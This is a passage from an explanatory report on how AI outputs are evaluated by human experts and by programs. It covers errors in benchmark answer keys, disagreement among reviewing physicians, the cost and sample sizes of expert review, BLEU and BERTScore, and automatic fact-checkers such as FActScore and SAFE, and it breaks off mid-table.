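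The experts did more than copy the agent. After the audit, they were right more often than the agent, which was right about 73% of the time. When the agent contradicted an expert's correct verdict, the expert kept that verdict in 19 of 23 cases. But the experts corrected none of the 16 items that both they and the agent had got wrong. Under the procedure, experts only have to make a decision when their verdict differs from the agent's, so errors they share with the agent can go unnoticed.

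Huang and colleagues describe no round in which experts rechecked the claims without AI, so it is impossible to say how much a second look alone would have achieved. The 90.9% is these experts' accuracy with several rounds of AI arguments to read, not the accuracy of a specialist working alone.

### When the answer key is wrong

Hidden test items measure accuracy only if their answers are right, and experts usually write those answers too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, each with a solution. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have failed several of them, but when the physicists rechecked those problems, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. After they corrected these, the model's answer was right in every disputed case, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

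Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They had physicists examine questions from six published tests. In four of the tests, they focused on questions where every answer from one strong model had been marked wrong. Of 308 apparent errors, 194 came from a faulty question or answer key, 95 from a marking program or LLM judge that rejected a correct answer, and only 19 from the model.

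These proportions do not apply to whole tests, because the physicists mostly checked questions that were likely to be faulty. Even so, they judged as defective at least 43% (86 of 202) of the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions written by academics.

In one question from another test, the author asked for an energy without saying which of two conventions to use, and the two conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four. A nitrate limit given without its convention is ambiguous in the same way.

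Labels on written claims can be wrong as well. Huang and colleagues compared their AI checker with 188 labels from a dataset of scientific claims and found 29 disagreements. In 12 of these, the evidence in the dataset did not support the label. In one case, the claim that the gene *CHEK2* is not associated with breast cancer was labelled as true. The cited study found no convincing link with common variants of the gene, but its data suggested that a rare variant might raise the risk.

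Researchers tend to recheck an answer key when a good model disagrees with it, so they find more of the mistakes that lower the model's score than of those that raise it. This matters less for *TheoPhysEval*, because a model is unlikely to match a wrong numerical answer by accident, though it can easily match a wrong true-or-false label.

### When physicians disagree

A treatment plan is harder to mark than a calculation. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied two outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after reading feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

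These on-site physicians judged that 64% of the original plans contained an error. With AI help, the share was 0.9 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Three academic physicians also reviewed the records of 59 of these patients, with two reviewing each case. They had the written notes and test results but had not seen the patients. The table compares the two groups' verdicts on those 59 cases:

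| | Academic physicians | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Change with AI help | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Could the change be due to chance? | Unlikely | Yes |

The academic physicians clearly preferred the AI-assisted plans, while the on-site physicians had no clear preference. Abaluck and colleagues report that the two groups disagreed substantially about which plans would harm patients and whether the original or AI-assisted plan was better. The researchers had chosen these patients because the on-site physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large change after the AI feedback, so the two groups might disagree less about a typical patient. With only 59 patients, there could also be a moderate benefit that the on-site ratings were too few to detect.

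Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic physicians gave the model more credit for recommending extra treatment. They had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks. The on-site physicians had talked to the patients and may have had good reason to doubt that the treatment would work for them.

Laboratory tests provided a check independent of both groups. AI help changed which tests the health workers ordered for malaria, urinary infections and anaemia, but they did not find significantly more cases. This is consistent with the on-site physicians' view but does not settle the disagreement about blood pressure.

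Clinicians can also disagree when they have the same material. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026), 15 clinicians rated four kinds of AI output: answers to health questions from Reddit, health images and videos, answers to pharmacists' training questions, and letters between doctors. They also rated some replies by Reddit users whom the site had tagged as physicians. The clinicians used a four-point scale to rate how far they agreed that each output met ten criteria, such as accuracy, safety and empathy, and could mark a criterion as not applicable.

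In a study by Cornelisse and colleagues, two clinicians gave the same rating 30.8% to 53.4% of the time, depending on the kind of output. When the study merged "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree", the range rose to 59.3% to 79.6%. Many of the differences were therefore in how strongly the clinicians agreed or disagreed that an output met a criterion. But in about a fifth to two-fifths of comparisons, they still disagreed about whether the output met the criterion or whether the criterion applied.

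Their scores on Gwet's AC2, a version of the statistic that gives partial credit for similar ratings, ranged from 0.49 to 0.80. Cornelisse and colleagues chose it because it is less affected than some alternatives when one rating is much more common than the others. As with the 200 claims, kappa might have shown less agreement.

The instructions, which were to imagine an expert's answer and then rate the output, may explain some of the disagreement. Eight of the 15 clinicians said they were only "somewhat confident" about doing this. Two clinicians with different ideal answers in mind could both follow the rubric correctly and give different ratings.

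### Is the disagreement a mistake?

A disagreement involves a mistake if evidence that both reviewers accept would settle it. If they know the same facts and still disagree, they may be weighing those facts differently. In the well-water plan, disagreements could have several causes:

| Cause | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer missed a fact | One passes "44 mg/L as nitrogen" | Check the EPA table and correct the verdict |
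| The wording is ambiguous | A limit of 10 mg/L "of nitrate" | State which convention applies, then review again |
| Reviewers have different information | One knows that snow closes the road to three wells | Share the information, then review again |
| The evidence is incomplete | Whether six results a year are enough | Record the uncertainty or collect more data |
| Reviewers have different priorities | Testing all 20 wells every second month, or ten wells every month | Report both views to the officer |

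In the last example, both schedules need 120 tests. One covers every household, while the other gives a better chance of catching a short rise in nitrate. Chemistry can inform the choice, but the county has to decide which matters more. Averaging the reviewers' scores would hide that choice.

The Nigerian physicians may have disagreed for more than one of these reasons. If the on-site physicians knew that a patient could not afford a drug, they could have told the academic physicians. But if the two groups weighed a distant risk of stroke against the burden of daily treatment differently, more information might not have led them to agree.

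### Remedies and their limits

Training can resolve some differences between reviewers before they affect the results. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a panel of six Kenyan family physicians went through the rubric and then discussed unclear ratings together before scoring began. Thirteen of the 15 clinicians who worked with Cornelisse and colleagues found an introductory meeting with worked examples helpful, though this does not show that the meeting made their ratings more accurate. Training can also lead reviewers to agree on a wrong answer, for example if the trainer has misunderstood the nitrate limit.

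Blinding reduces the influence of reviewers' opinions about AI, but reviewers may still guess the source. The on-site physicians in Nigeria identified the AI-assisted plan somewhat more often than chance, and they tended to rate a plan higher when they thought it had AI help. Adjusting for their guesses barely changed the result.

The order of the texts can also affect ratings, since the Nigerian physicians tended to rate whichever plan they read first more harshly. For almost the first month, a software fault always put the unassisted plan first. Abaluck and colleagues left those physicians' ratings out of their comparison and used only patients seen after they had fixed the fault.

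Adding reviewers may help little if they decide by majority vote. If three reviewers each independently catch 53% of errors, a majority vote would catch about 55%. If a single objection were enough to send a claim back for checking, the three would catch about 90%. But they would also raise more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of sound claims, the group would send back about 14% of them.

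These figures also depend on reviewers working independently. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that second reviewers slightly outside their field often deferred to the first reviewer, which raised agreement without necessarily improving accuracy. Reviewers should therefore record their own verdicts before they see anyone else's, including an AI's.

In adjudication, a third person, often a more senior expert, settles disputes between reviewers. With the 200 claims, the adjudicator would see only the 28 on which the reviewers disagreed. If two independent reviewers each catch 53% of errors, both will miss the same 22%, so even a perfect adjudicator could raise the share caught to only 78%. Sending the adjudicator a random sample of agreed verdicts would at least show how common shared mistakes are.

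McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn that a simple majority vote can suppress a legitimate minority view, and that a single adjudicator can have too much influence over the result. When experts disagree about priorities, recording both positions is better than choosing one.

Hidden test items can reveal mistakes that all the reviewers share, but each reviewer needs to see many of them. If a reviewer gets eight out of ten right, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 44% to 97%. The items should include enough true claims to show whether the reviewer objects too often, and evaluators should report results for true and false claims separately. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, and nobody can write a test item with a known answer for a question that depends on priorities.

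Written reasons let a reader tell these cases apart. A "fail" with no explanation on the well-water plan could refer to the unit, the word "legal" or the missing advice to households. Cornelisse and colleagues collected 4,010 comments along with the ratings and could therefore identify recurring complaints, such as missing references. Reasons can also mislead. Confident arguments for wrong verdicts sometimes persuaded the experts who audited the deep research reports, so an adjudicator should open the source a reviewer cites before accepting the argument.

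### What evaluators should disclose

Readers can only judge a review if they know who did it and how. The STREAM standard sets out what AI developers should report when they publish tests of whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. For answers that people grade, it has a minimum requirement and a fuller one:

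| Topic | Minimum | For full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key or rubric | Who wrote it, with their qualifications and affiliation, or which public test it came from | Any quality checks, and what happened to ambiguous questions |
| Graders | Their qualifications and affiliations | How many there were, how the evaluator recruited them, and any training |
| Grading process | What the instructions and rubric said, and whether grading was blind | How many people graded each answer independently, and how they resolved disagreements |
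| Agreement | Whether it was high | A suitable statistic such as Cohen's kappa, or a description of the disagreements if no statistic fits |

Evaluators should also report any disagreement that could change the conclusion about what the model can do. Two graders might agree on 95% of a model's answers but disagree about the one step that determines whether a dangerous procedure would work.

The standard applies to the quality of the report, not of the test, so an evaluator could get full credit for disclosing poor agreement. McCaslin and colleagues provide sample wording for an imaginary test in which three graders score each answer. The graders disagree on 23% of the questions, discuss each dispute for 15 minutes, and drop the question if they still disagree. The dropped questions probably include some of the hardest to judge, so the final score is for an easier test than the original.

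None of the requirements for human graders covers how accurate they were on items with known answers. An evaluator could report this in a sentence or two by giving the number of hidden test items, the share of planted errors the graders caught, and the share of sound answers they rejected.

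## What expert review costs and why the cost grows

Second reviewers, adjudicators and hidden test items all use expert hours that somebody has to pay for. An evaluator can estimate the basic bill for a claim-by-claim check with one multiplication:

cost = outputs × claims per output × minutes per claim ÷ 60 × hourly pay × reviewers per claim

The evaluator also pays to recruit and train reviewers and to settle their disputes. The cost of checking is proportional to the length of the outputs, the time each claim takes to check, and the experts' rate, so doubling all three makes checking cost eight times as much.

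### A report with 200 claims

Suppose two experts, each paid $100 an hour, both check all 200 claims in a research report and spend ten minutes on each claim. Each expert works just over 33 hours and earns $3,333, so the review costs $6,667.

The safeguards add to this. Hidden test items made up about a quarter of each batch in Huang and colleagues' study, and the same share here would add 67 items. If the two experts disagreed on 28 claims, as in the earlier example, a third expert might need 15 minutes to settle each one.

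| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two readings of the report | 200 × 10 minutes × $100 an hour × 2 | $6,667 |
| Hidden test items | 67 × 10 minutes × $100 an hour × 2 | $2,233 |
| Adjudication | 28 × 15 minutes × $100 an hour | $700 |
| Training | 4 hours × $100 an hour × 2 | $800 |
| Total | | $10,400 |

If the same two people reviewed ten reports, training would add only $80 to each. The cost of adjudication depends on how much the experts disagree. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), which tests methods of grading research reports, agreement between experts was 55%. At that rate, the adjudicator would have to settle 90 disputes, which would cost $2,250.

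The table does not include recruitment. Patwardhan and colleagues required their professionals to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Some recruits also drop out. Si and colleagues recruited 66 researchers to carry out ideas and 43 finished, or about three recruits for every two completed projects.

The well-water plan is much cheaper to review. At the same pace and pay, two experts could check its twelve claims for $400. If each spent another hour working through the steps, the total would be $600, the price of 24 laboratory tests. Spending 12% of the officer's budget on review seems reasonable, since the storage fault alone could waste all of it.

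### What researchers have paid

The prices below come from three of the studies in earlier sections. Some of the hourly rates and times are calculated from the other figures.

| Work | Pay per hour | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check one short biography (Min and colleagues) | $15–25 | 10–16 minutes | $4 |
| Review one finished research project (Si and colleagues) | $57 | 52.5 minutes | $50 |
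| Compare finished professional work on a new task (Patwardhan and colleagues) | $47 | 109 minutes | $86 |
| Carry out one research idea (Si and colleagues) | $20, plus a $600 bonus | 102 hours | $2,641 |

The biographies contained about 34 facts on average, so $4 paid for less than half a minute of checking per fact. The freelancers could work that fast because they searched only Wikipedia and checked three biographies of the same person together. Even at that rate, checking all 6,500 biographies in the study's larger test would have cost $26,000, and Min and colleagues used their automated version instead. Relying only on Wikipedia also caused some errors. When Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 facts about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, they found support for three.

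Carrying out the research ideas cost about $114,000, not counting computing. Nineteen people spent an average of 112.6 hours each on human ideas, and 24 spent an average of 93.7 hours each on AI ideas, about 4,388 hours in all. At $20 an hour, that comes to $87,764, and the 43 bonuses add $25,800. Reviewing the results cost much less, at $9,050 for 181 reviews. An experienced researcher would probably not have done the work for $20 an hour alone, but participants could keep their projects and turn them into papers of their own.

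Human grading of one model on GDPval takes 1,980 comparisons and about 2,000 hours, a full working year for one person. At $47 an hour, that costs about $94,000. The cost rises to $170,000 if every comparison takes 109 minutes, the time graders needed for a task they had not seen before. Patwardhan and colleagues based the hourly rate on the median wage for each occupation and say that experts this experienced would probably cost more. They tested seven models, so grading would take seven working years if the experts judged each model separately.

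### Checking costs more than generating

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated whether a professional would save money by starting from a model's draft. The professional reviews the draft and, if it is not good enough, does the whole job again. With *w* as the share of drafts that are good enough, the expected cost is:

cost of draft + cost of review + (1 − *w*) × cost of doing the job

A professional's work cost $361 per task on average. GPT-5's draft cost about 76 cents, and reviewing it cost $86. Since *w* was 39%, the professional would have to redo 61% of the tasks. The expected cost per task is therefore 0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361, or about $307, which is 15% less than the professional's. Leaving out the review and the repeated work would make the model look 474 times cheaper than the professional.

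A model whose drafts were always good enough would still cost about $87 per task, nearly all of it for review. As long as an expert checks every draft this thoroughly, even a free model could cut the professional's $361 only by a factor of about four. The comparison slightly understates the model's savings, because a supervisor would often review a professional's work too. But it also leaves out the cost of any catastrophic mistakes the reviewer misses.

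### What expert graders earn

Mercor, in San Francisco, is one of the largest companies recruiting professionals to write and grade tasks for AI developers. In *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*, Angelo (2026) reported for Fortune that Mercor's contractors use detailed rubrics to grade AI systems on tasks such as drafting a legal brief. Advertised pay ranged from $10 an hour for some bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts, and averaged $86. Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 and was paying experts about $2 million a day.

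In late 2026, Mercor reports paying an average of $90 an hour and more than $4 million a day in total. Average pay has risen by about 5% while total payouts have doubled, so most of the extra money has paid for more hours. At $90 an hour, $4 million covers about 44,000 hours a day, though some of that time goes to writing tasks and other work besides grading.

Pay depends heavily on expertise. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts the national average for all AI trainers at $31 an hour in early 2026. Mercor's own listings offer more. *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* pays $50 to $60 an hour for current postgraduates or people with two or three years' experience, and *Expert Model Trainer* pays $50 to $140. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for labelling by expert oncologists, with some tasks taking several hours. At $500 an hour, two oncologists would charge more than $33,000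 to read the 200-claim report.

Rates also vary for similar work. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, compares platforms' median advertised rates for jobs open to US residents. On December 4, 2026, the rate for law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. These categories are broad, so some of the gap probably reflects different kinds of work.

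An evaluator who hires reviewers through a platform pays more than the reviewers receive. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that contractors receive 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue. At that share, a client pays $129 to $150 for each hour that earns an expert $90.

### Why cheaper reviewers are no simple remedy

Some expert review costs far less than this. *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal advice in Chinese civil cases, paid two reviewers with master's degrees in law $15 an hour. Each took 15 hours to decide whether 800 requests for advice were complete, which is about 67 seconds and 28 cents per request. At their hourly rate, two readings of the 200-claim report would cost $1,000. But an evaluator can't send American legal advice to a specialist in Chinese law, and 67 seconds is enough only for a narrow question.

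Another way to save money is to replace one expert at $100 an hour with five non-experts at $20. If each independently caught 20% of the errors, the five together would catch 67%, more than the 53% assumed for a specialist in the previous section. But non-experts tend to miss the same errors for the same reason. All five might pass the "44 mg/L" in the well-water plan, for example, because none of them knows that the unit matters.

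The five non-experts would also raise more false alarms. Suppose 180 of the report's 200 claims are sound and each non-expert wrongly objects to 10% of them. About 74 sound claims would then draw an objection from at least one of the five. An expert would need more than 12 hours just to clear them, at a cost of over $1,200.

A fixed fee can make costs easier to predict, but it rewards rushing. At $50 a review, a reviewer who finishes in half an hour earns $100 an hour, while a careful one who takes 90 minutes earns about $33 an hour. *RAVEL* (2026) reports paying writing experts $10 to score each set of nine texts, or about $1.11 a score. Two people scored each text, and the five experts who agreed best with the others rechecked the data the researchers planned to release. This would catch careless scores, but experts chosen for their agreement with others aren't necessarily accurate.

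### Why the bill grows

As models take on harder work, their outputs get longer and each claim takes more time to check. Huang and colleagues note that a research report may contain hundreds of claims and that checking a difficult one can take hours. The expert may have to read several papers in full, because the source the report cites could be outdated or disputed. If 20 of the 200 claims took two hours each and the rest still took ten minutes each, the two readings would cost $14,000 instead of $6,667.

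Evaluators often respond by checking very little. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, experts chose five to eight central claims from each report and checked their citations. In *Causal Evidence Extraction and Triangulation in Crisis Reports using Large Language Models* (2026), experts annotated 100 of 8,029 humanitarian reports, just over 1%. Many of these reports were long and described several interventions and their outcomes.

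Expert review is hard to make cheaper at scale because expertise is narrow. Huang and colleagues found that checking becomes much harder even slightly outside a specialist's field, and they considered it impractical to find several qualified people for every report. An evaluator with reports from five fields may have to recruit and train five experts, each for only a few days' work.

Secrecy can further shrink the pool of reviewers. SecureBio explains that the most realistic tests of whether a model could help someone cause harm may be too dangerous to publish. Evaluators can share these tests privately with outside auditors, but they have to find people who know the subject and can be trusted with the material.

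New models also make old reviews out of date. According to SecureBio, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, but running it on a new model costs a fraction of that. The saving is largest when a program can grade the answers. For *Deep-Reporter* (2026), a system that writes illustrated reports, researchers spent about 420 hours building and checking a test, at roughly $20 an hour. They can reuse that work, worth about $8,400, with every new model. But if experts have to read the answers, they must repeat the review for each model. Full human grading of four new models a year on GDPval would take four people working full-time.

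#### Falling prices for models

Using AI models is getting cheaper, but expert time is not. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a difficult science exam for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

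At the first price, $100 buys about 333 answers, and at the second it buys 250,000. The exam is multiple-choice, so a program can mark it. But if every answer needed ten minutes of an expert's time, review would take 56 hours at the first price and nearly 42,000 hours, or about 20 working years, at the second. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what people pay for AI. Their figures are also for a fixed level of performance, so someone who always switches to the newest model may save much less.

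Expert review costs far more than grading by a model. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 2,304 research reports for $629, or 27 cents each. Ten people with PhD-level training reviewed 12 reports, which required 3,695 separate rubric checks. Checking all 2,304 reports in the same detail would take about 709,000 checks. If two people made each check, each taking one minute and earning $90 an hour, the total would be about $2.1 million. This comparison covers only cost and doesn't show whether the model's grades are right.

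### How many judgements are enough

An evaluator who wants to know how often a model's plans are acceptable can have experts judge a random sample. If they accept a share *p* of *n* plans, the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The margin is widest when *p* is 50%. A margin of three percentage points then requires 1.96² × 0.25/0.03², or about 1,070, judgements. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many judgements. The table shows the cost at two of the prices above.

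| Margin of error | Independent judgements | Cost at $50 each | Cost at $86 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | $4,900 | $8,300 |
| ±5 points | 385 | $19,300 | $33,100 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | $53,400 | $91,800 |
| ±1.5 points | 4,269 | $213,000 | $367,000 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | $480,000 | $826,000 |

A better model needs fewer judgements for the same margin of error. At an acceptance rate of 90%, 385 are enough for ±3 percentage points. But the failure rate could then be anywhere from 7% to 13%, so the evaluator may want a narrower margin. Good models can also have similar acceptance rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 90% and 92%, an evaluator would need about 3,200 independent judgements of each model. Giving both models the same tasks and comparing them task by task can reduce that number.

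#### When judgements are not independent

Two claims from the same report provide less independent evidence than two from different reports, because a model that misread one study may repeat the mistake throughout its answer. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of judgements by 1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*, where *k* is the number of claims from each report and *r* measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

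With 40 claims per report and a modest *r* of 0.1, the divisor is 4.9. The 1,068 judgements are then only as precise as about 218 independent ones, and the margin is ±6.6 points instead of ±3. Checking fewer claims in each of more reports is therefore often better, although the experts then spend more time in total getting to know the reports.

The same problem affects GDPval, where nine comparisons share each task. If its 1,980 comparisons were independent, the margin at a 50% win rate would be ±2.2 points. If all nine comparisons for a task always came out the same way, the margin would be ±6.6 points, the same as for 220 independent comparisons. The true margin is somewhere between the two.

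### What small samples do to conclusions

A small sample can put two models in the wrong order. Suppose experts would accept 65% of one model's plans and 60% of another's. If they judge 50 plans from each, the worse model will come out ahead about 27% of the time. With 500 from each, this falls to about 5%.

On Mercor's legal test with Harvey, Gemini 4 Argon leads with 27.4% and Muse Wonder has 23.0%. Mercor publishes a margin of error of about five points for each score, so the 4.4-point gap could be due to chance.

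Small samples are even less reliable for ruling out rare, serious faults. An evaluator who reads ten plans and finds none dangerous can be 95% confident only that fewer than 26% of the model's plans are dangerous. To lower that limit to 1%, experts would need to read 299 plans without finding a dangerous one. At $400 per plan, the price of checking the claims in the well-water plan, this would cost about $120,000. The 1% limit would also hold only if the experts never missed a danger.

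Laboratory trials have the same weakness and cost much more. SecureBio describes a cheap version, with ten friends in a rented laboratory for a weekend, as "hardly better than anecdata".

Spending more on expert review does not always make the results much more certain. With 43 projects, Si and colleagues could not establish whether human or AI ideas turned out better. Halving the margin of error would take about 172 projects and cost roughly $454,000 at the same pay, or about $1.7 million at Mercor's average rate of $90 an hour with the bonuses unchanged.

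Evaluators on a small budget can find more errors per hour by checking the claims that seem most important or doubtful, as Huang and colleagues did. The share of false claims among these will usually be higher than in the whole report, so it is not an estimate of the report's error rate. Estimating that rate requires a random sample, and the expert will spend most of the time confirming claims that are sound.

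## Word-overlap scores and automatic fact-checkers

Few evaluators can pay experts $400 to check each plan a model writes, so researchers also use programs to check outputs. The oldest programs compare an output's wording with a reference answer that a person wrote in advance. Later ones search for evidence about each claim, and some recent ones predict which words are false without looking anything up.

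### Counting shared words

BLEU, which dates from 2002, scores machine translations. For each length from one to four words, a program calculates the share of word sequences in the machine translation that also appear in a human translation of the same text. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score of very short translations. Each sequence in the human translation can match only once, so repeating a word does not help.

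*ROUGE* (2004) introduced similar measures for summaries. They count the words, word sequences and word pairs that a computer's summary shares with one or more human summaries. ROUGE puts more weight on recall, which is how much of the human text reappears in the computer's summary.

These programs need a reference because they have no other information about what a good answer contains. References work better for translation than for advice because the original text determines the meaning of every correct translation, although the wording still varies. *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in MT Research* reproduces several human translations of one sentence about a man on his way to a plane, who "appeared calm" in one and "seemed quite calm" in another. Evaluators can allow for this by using several references, but that is less practical for plans, which vary more.

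Suppose the reference for the well-water plan contains the sentence "The limit is 10 milligrams per litre measured as nitrogen". The table shows how three other sentences would score against it. In the third sentence, "nitrate-N" is chemists' shorthand for nitrate measured as nitrogen.

| Sentence | Correct? | Reference words it contains | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit is 44 milligrams per litre measured as nitrogen | No | 9 of 10 | 0.66 |
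| The limit is 44 milligrams per litre measured as nitrate | Yes | 8 of 10 | 0.53 |
| Wells must stay under 10 mg/L nitrate-N | Yes | 1 of 10 | 0 |

The dangerous sentence gets the highest score. It shares 9 of 10 words, 7 of 9 two-word sequences, 5 of 8 three-word sequences and 3 of 7 four-word sequences with the reference, and the geometric mean of those shares is 0.66. Correcting the unit instead of the number makes the sentence true but lowers its score, because one more word differs from the reference. The last sentence scores zero because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference.

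BERTScore was an attempt to give credit for meaning. In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same as the reference. BERTScore uses BERT, an early Google language model, to turn each token into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. The program pairs each token in the output with the most similar token in the reference, and the average similarity is the precision. Doing the same from the reference to the output gives the recall, and the final score combines the two.

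This helps with synonyms but not much with wrong numbers. In the well-water example, "10" and "44" are numbers in the same position with the same neighbours, so BERT may well represent them similarly. If that pair had a similarity of 0.8 and the other nine pairs had 1, the false sentence would score 0.98.

### Where overlap scores are still useful

Overlap scores work best as averages over many texts, because a good translation that scores low for its unusual wording has little effect on an average over thousands of sentences. Zhang and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of systems in a 2018 translation competition. For six of the seven languages translated into English, BLEU's correlation with the human ratings was at least 0.97 and BERTScore's was about 0.99. For Turkish, which had only five systems, BLEU's correlation fell to 0.66 and BERTScore's to 0.50.

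An overlap score is good enough for checking whether a new version of a translation system is roughly as good as the last one. Developers can also use it as a cheap way to detect that an update has changed a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, but someone then has to read the answers to find out whether they got worse.

Researchers still use these scores for less suitable tasks. *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025) describes a system that analysed air quality during the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. The paper uses BERTScore where a reference text exists, citing the score's high correlation with human judgement. But Zhang and colleagues measured that correlation on translations and image captions, so it is weak evidence that BERTScore can distinguish good advice about smoke from bad.

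### How an automatic fact-checker works

An automatic fact-checker does not need a reference answer, but it does need a source of evidence. For the well-water plan, it would work like this:

1. **Split.** A language model divides the plan into claims, such as "The limit for nitrate is 44 mg/L as nitrogen".
2. **Search.** A program looks for passages about each claim, either in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or on the web.
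3. **Compare.** A language model reads the claim next to the passages and labels it as supported or not.
4. **Count.** The program calculates the factual precision from the labels.

The result depends heavily on the search. If the search finds the EPA table, the model can reject the claim. But if it finds a passage that gives 44 mg/L for nitrate by weight, a model that overlooks the unit will accept the claim.

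For FActScore, Min and colleagues automated their checks of biographies in this way, using Wikipedia as the source. They tried several versions of the comparison step. In some, the language model answered from memory. In others, it received Wikipedia passages, and a few of these versions added a second test that hid each word of the claim in turn and estimated from Wikipedia's text how likely that word was. The table compares three versions with the human annotators. LLaMA is a small language model from Meta.

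| Who or what checked the facts | InstructGPT's biographies | ChatGPT's biographies | Perplexity's biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT, from memory | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| ChatGPT, with passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| LLaMA, with passages and the hidden-word test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

ChatGPT accepted far too many facts when it had no evidence, but came much closer to the human scores when it was given passages. Min and colleagues report an error of less than two percentage points, but no single version of the fact-checker in the table achieves that for all three systems. The LLaMA version is within two points for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but almost ten points off for Perplexity. Someone testing a new model would not know which version to trust, so Min and colleagues recommend running two and reporting how well they agree.

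The method is more reliable for ranking models. Both versions with passages ranked the three systems correctly. When Min and colleagues used them to rank 12 models and a set of human-written biographies, the two versions' scores had a correlation of 0.99.

A checker can also get the total right while misjudging many individual claims. If 60 of 100 claims are supported, and the checker rejects ten of those and accepts ten unsupported ones, its score of 60% is exactly right but 20 of its verdicts are wrong. Min and colleagues found a milder version of this. LLaMA misjudged more individual facts than ChatGPT, but its mistakes largely cancelled out, while most of ChatGPT's were in the same direction. A developer comparing two models might therefore prefer LLaMA's totals, but the health officer needs to know whether one particular claim is true and would be better off with ChatGPT.

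### SAFE and the human annotators

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, is the subject of the best-known claim that a program checks facts better than people. Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). SAFE uses Google Search, while FActScore relies on Wikipedia. For each fact, a language model writes a search query, reads the short extracts that Google returns, and can search again before giving a verdict.

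Wei and colleagues ran SAFE on about 16,000 facts that people had already labelled. SAFE gave the same label 72% of the time, according to Maginative's *Google DeepMind's New Research Shows LLMs Can Outperform Humans in Fact-Checking*. In a random sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76, the human annotators in 19, and neither in 5. Checking an answer cost $0.19 with SAFE and $4 with people.

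Wei and colleagues described this as superhuman performance. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who objected that "superhuman" here might only mean better than an underpaid crowdworker. The details of the comparison support that objection:

- The human labels came from the freelancers in the FActScore study, who did not have to be experts and worked quickly.
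- The freelancers could use only the English Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the web.
- Wei and colleagues settled the 100 disagreements themselves, and they used the whole web to do it. If a newspaper confirmed a fact that Wikipedia did not mention, a freelancer who had correctly followed the instructions and marked it "Not-supported" would count as wrong.

The difference in evidence probably explains only part of SAFE's lead, since Min and colleagues found support on the wider web for few of the facts that Wikipedia did not support. Many of the other disagreements must have been ordinary mistakes by one side or the other.

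If the sample is representative, SAFE was right 57 percentage points more often than the freelancers on the 28% of facts where they disagreed, which makes its accuracy on the full set about 16 points higher than theirs. This is good evidence that a program can replace hurried non-experts for checking simple facts about people, at about a twentieth of the cost. The study included no experts, so it cannot show how SAFE compares with, for example, a water chemist checking a legal limit.

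A later study used professional fact-checkers' ratings as the standard. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 language models on more than 6,000 political claims. Each model had to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had given. The models struggled, but did better when given selected evidence. The scale is part of the difficulty, since two careful people could disagree about whether a claim is half true or mostly true.

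### Checking specialist reports

Research reports are harder to check than biographies because the evidence for a claim may be spread across a long paper or several papers. Huang and colleagues ran SAFE and other checkers on 621 sentences from the deep research reports that their PhD students had reviewed. All the checkers in the table used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI.

| Checker | Accuracy | Share of supported claims that it accepted |
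|---|---|---|
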